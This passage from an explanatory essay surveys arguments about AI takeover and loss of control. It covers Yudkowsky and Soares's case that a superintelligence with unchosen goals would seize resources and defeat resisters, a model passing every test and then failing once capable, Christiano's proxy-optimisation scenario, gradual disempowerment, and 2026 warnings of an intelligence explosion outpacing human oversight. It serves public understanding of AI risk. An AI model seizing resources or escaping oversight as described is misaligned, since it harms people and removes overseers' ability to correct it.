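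Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies train AI systems without being able to choose exactly what the systems end up wanting. A superintelligence that wanted something else would have reasons to take the resources people depend on, and could defeat anyone who resisted. The argument needs superintelligence to be attainable but doesn't strictly need a fast rise, because the title's claim would be just as true or false if building it took thirty years.

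Speed still affects how plausible Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is. They think people would get only one real attempt, because safety methods would have to work on the first machine capable of killing everyone. In a slow takeoff, engineers could study many machines that were nearly that capable and correct mistakes as they went. The usual reply is that a machine too weak to defeat humanity may behave quite differently from one that could, so a method might pass every test and then fail. Nobody can check this by experiment. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested their method for assessing safety decisions on the book's argument because the uncertainty and the stakes are both so high. They note that in the most uncertain cases, structural and theoretical arguments may have to replace direct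 measurements.

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and still thought that people might lose control. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, he argued that training makes machines good at whatever people can easily measure. For instance, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, when people want fewer crimes. As machines take over more decisions, the measured results would keep improving while the world moved further from what anyone wanted, and correcting course would get harder. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

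The clearest argument for risk that doesn't depend on a sudden arrival is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if nobody intends any harm. Some states that live off oil revenue already show this pattern, because a government that doesn't depend on taxes can ignore its citizens. People might notice this happening but be unable to stop it, because any company or country that kept using human labour would fall behind.

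This process could take decades, and it requires neither superintelligence nor a machine seizing power. Machines that were as good as people at most work, and cheaper, would be enough. Evidence against a fast takeoff therefore does little to make it less likely. Its likelihood is still hard to estimate, because voters and governments could respond in many ways over such a long time, for example by taxing AI and distributing the money.

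### How the arguments moved away from suddenness, and partly back

In a 2019 blog post, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski described how the case for worrying about AI had changed. Bostrom's book had combined the problem of giving machines the right goals with a sudden jump in capability. Christiano, Grace and others had since kept the problem of goals but no longer assumed a sudden jump. Other writers worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition slowly eroding what people value, and none of those dangers depends on a jump. Adamczewski observed that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given person.

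Around the same time, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the older arguments and found that they relied heavily on a scenario in which a single, very capable system appears in a world with nothing much like it. If capabilities grow smoothly, problems should first appear in weaker systems, while people can still fix them. Garfinkel thought the older arguments supported less confidence in disaster than many people had drawn from them, though he didn't conclude that AI was safe.

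A change of argument like this can look suspicious, as though people had settled on the conclusion first and looked for new reasons when the old ones weakened. But people may also change their arguments because they have thought harder about a real danger. Either way, the newer arguments have to be judged on their own evidence, and someone who became worried because they expected a sudden jump, and no longer expects one, should probably be less worried now.

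In 2026 the debate again centred on speed. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, 22 researchers, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), they cite models in which progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

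They fear that society couldn't adapt at such a pace, that people would lose oversight of the machines, and that no court, rival or parliament could restrain whoever controlled them. The first danger depends almost entirely on speed, while the other two could also develop slowly. The new warnings are about whole companies accelerating over months or years, whereas in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky imagined a single project improving over hours or weeks. There are now some measurements of whether companies are accelerating in this way.

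### If superintelligence is unattainable

Proof that superintelligence is impossible would rule out the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Bostrom's decisive lead in its original form, but a good deal of risk would remain. A terrorist could still use a capable but unremarkable AI system to design a dangerous virus, for example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

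The experts thought that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be at least an 85 per cent chance of one or more such catastrophes, but the risks overlap.

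AI researchers in general also worry most about dangers that don't require superintelligence. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, roughly 70 per cent about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Alliancy reports that when Cybernews asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use and 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval.

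The remaining risk also depends on where the limit lies. If machines could match people but never far exceed them, gradual disempowerment would still be possible, and so would an intelligence explosion that stopped near the human level and put millions of artificial workers into the economy within a year. If Landgrebe and Smith are right and machines can't even match people, companies will always need human workers for some jobs. That would protect those workers' bargaining power, but not necessarily anyone else's, and it wouldn't stop a government from using today's AI to watch its citizens.
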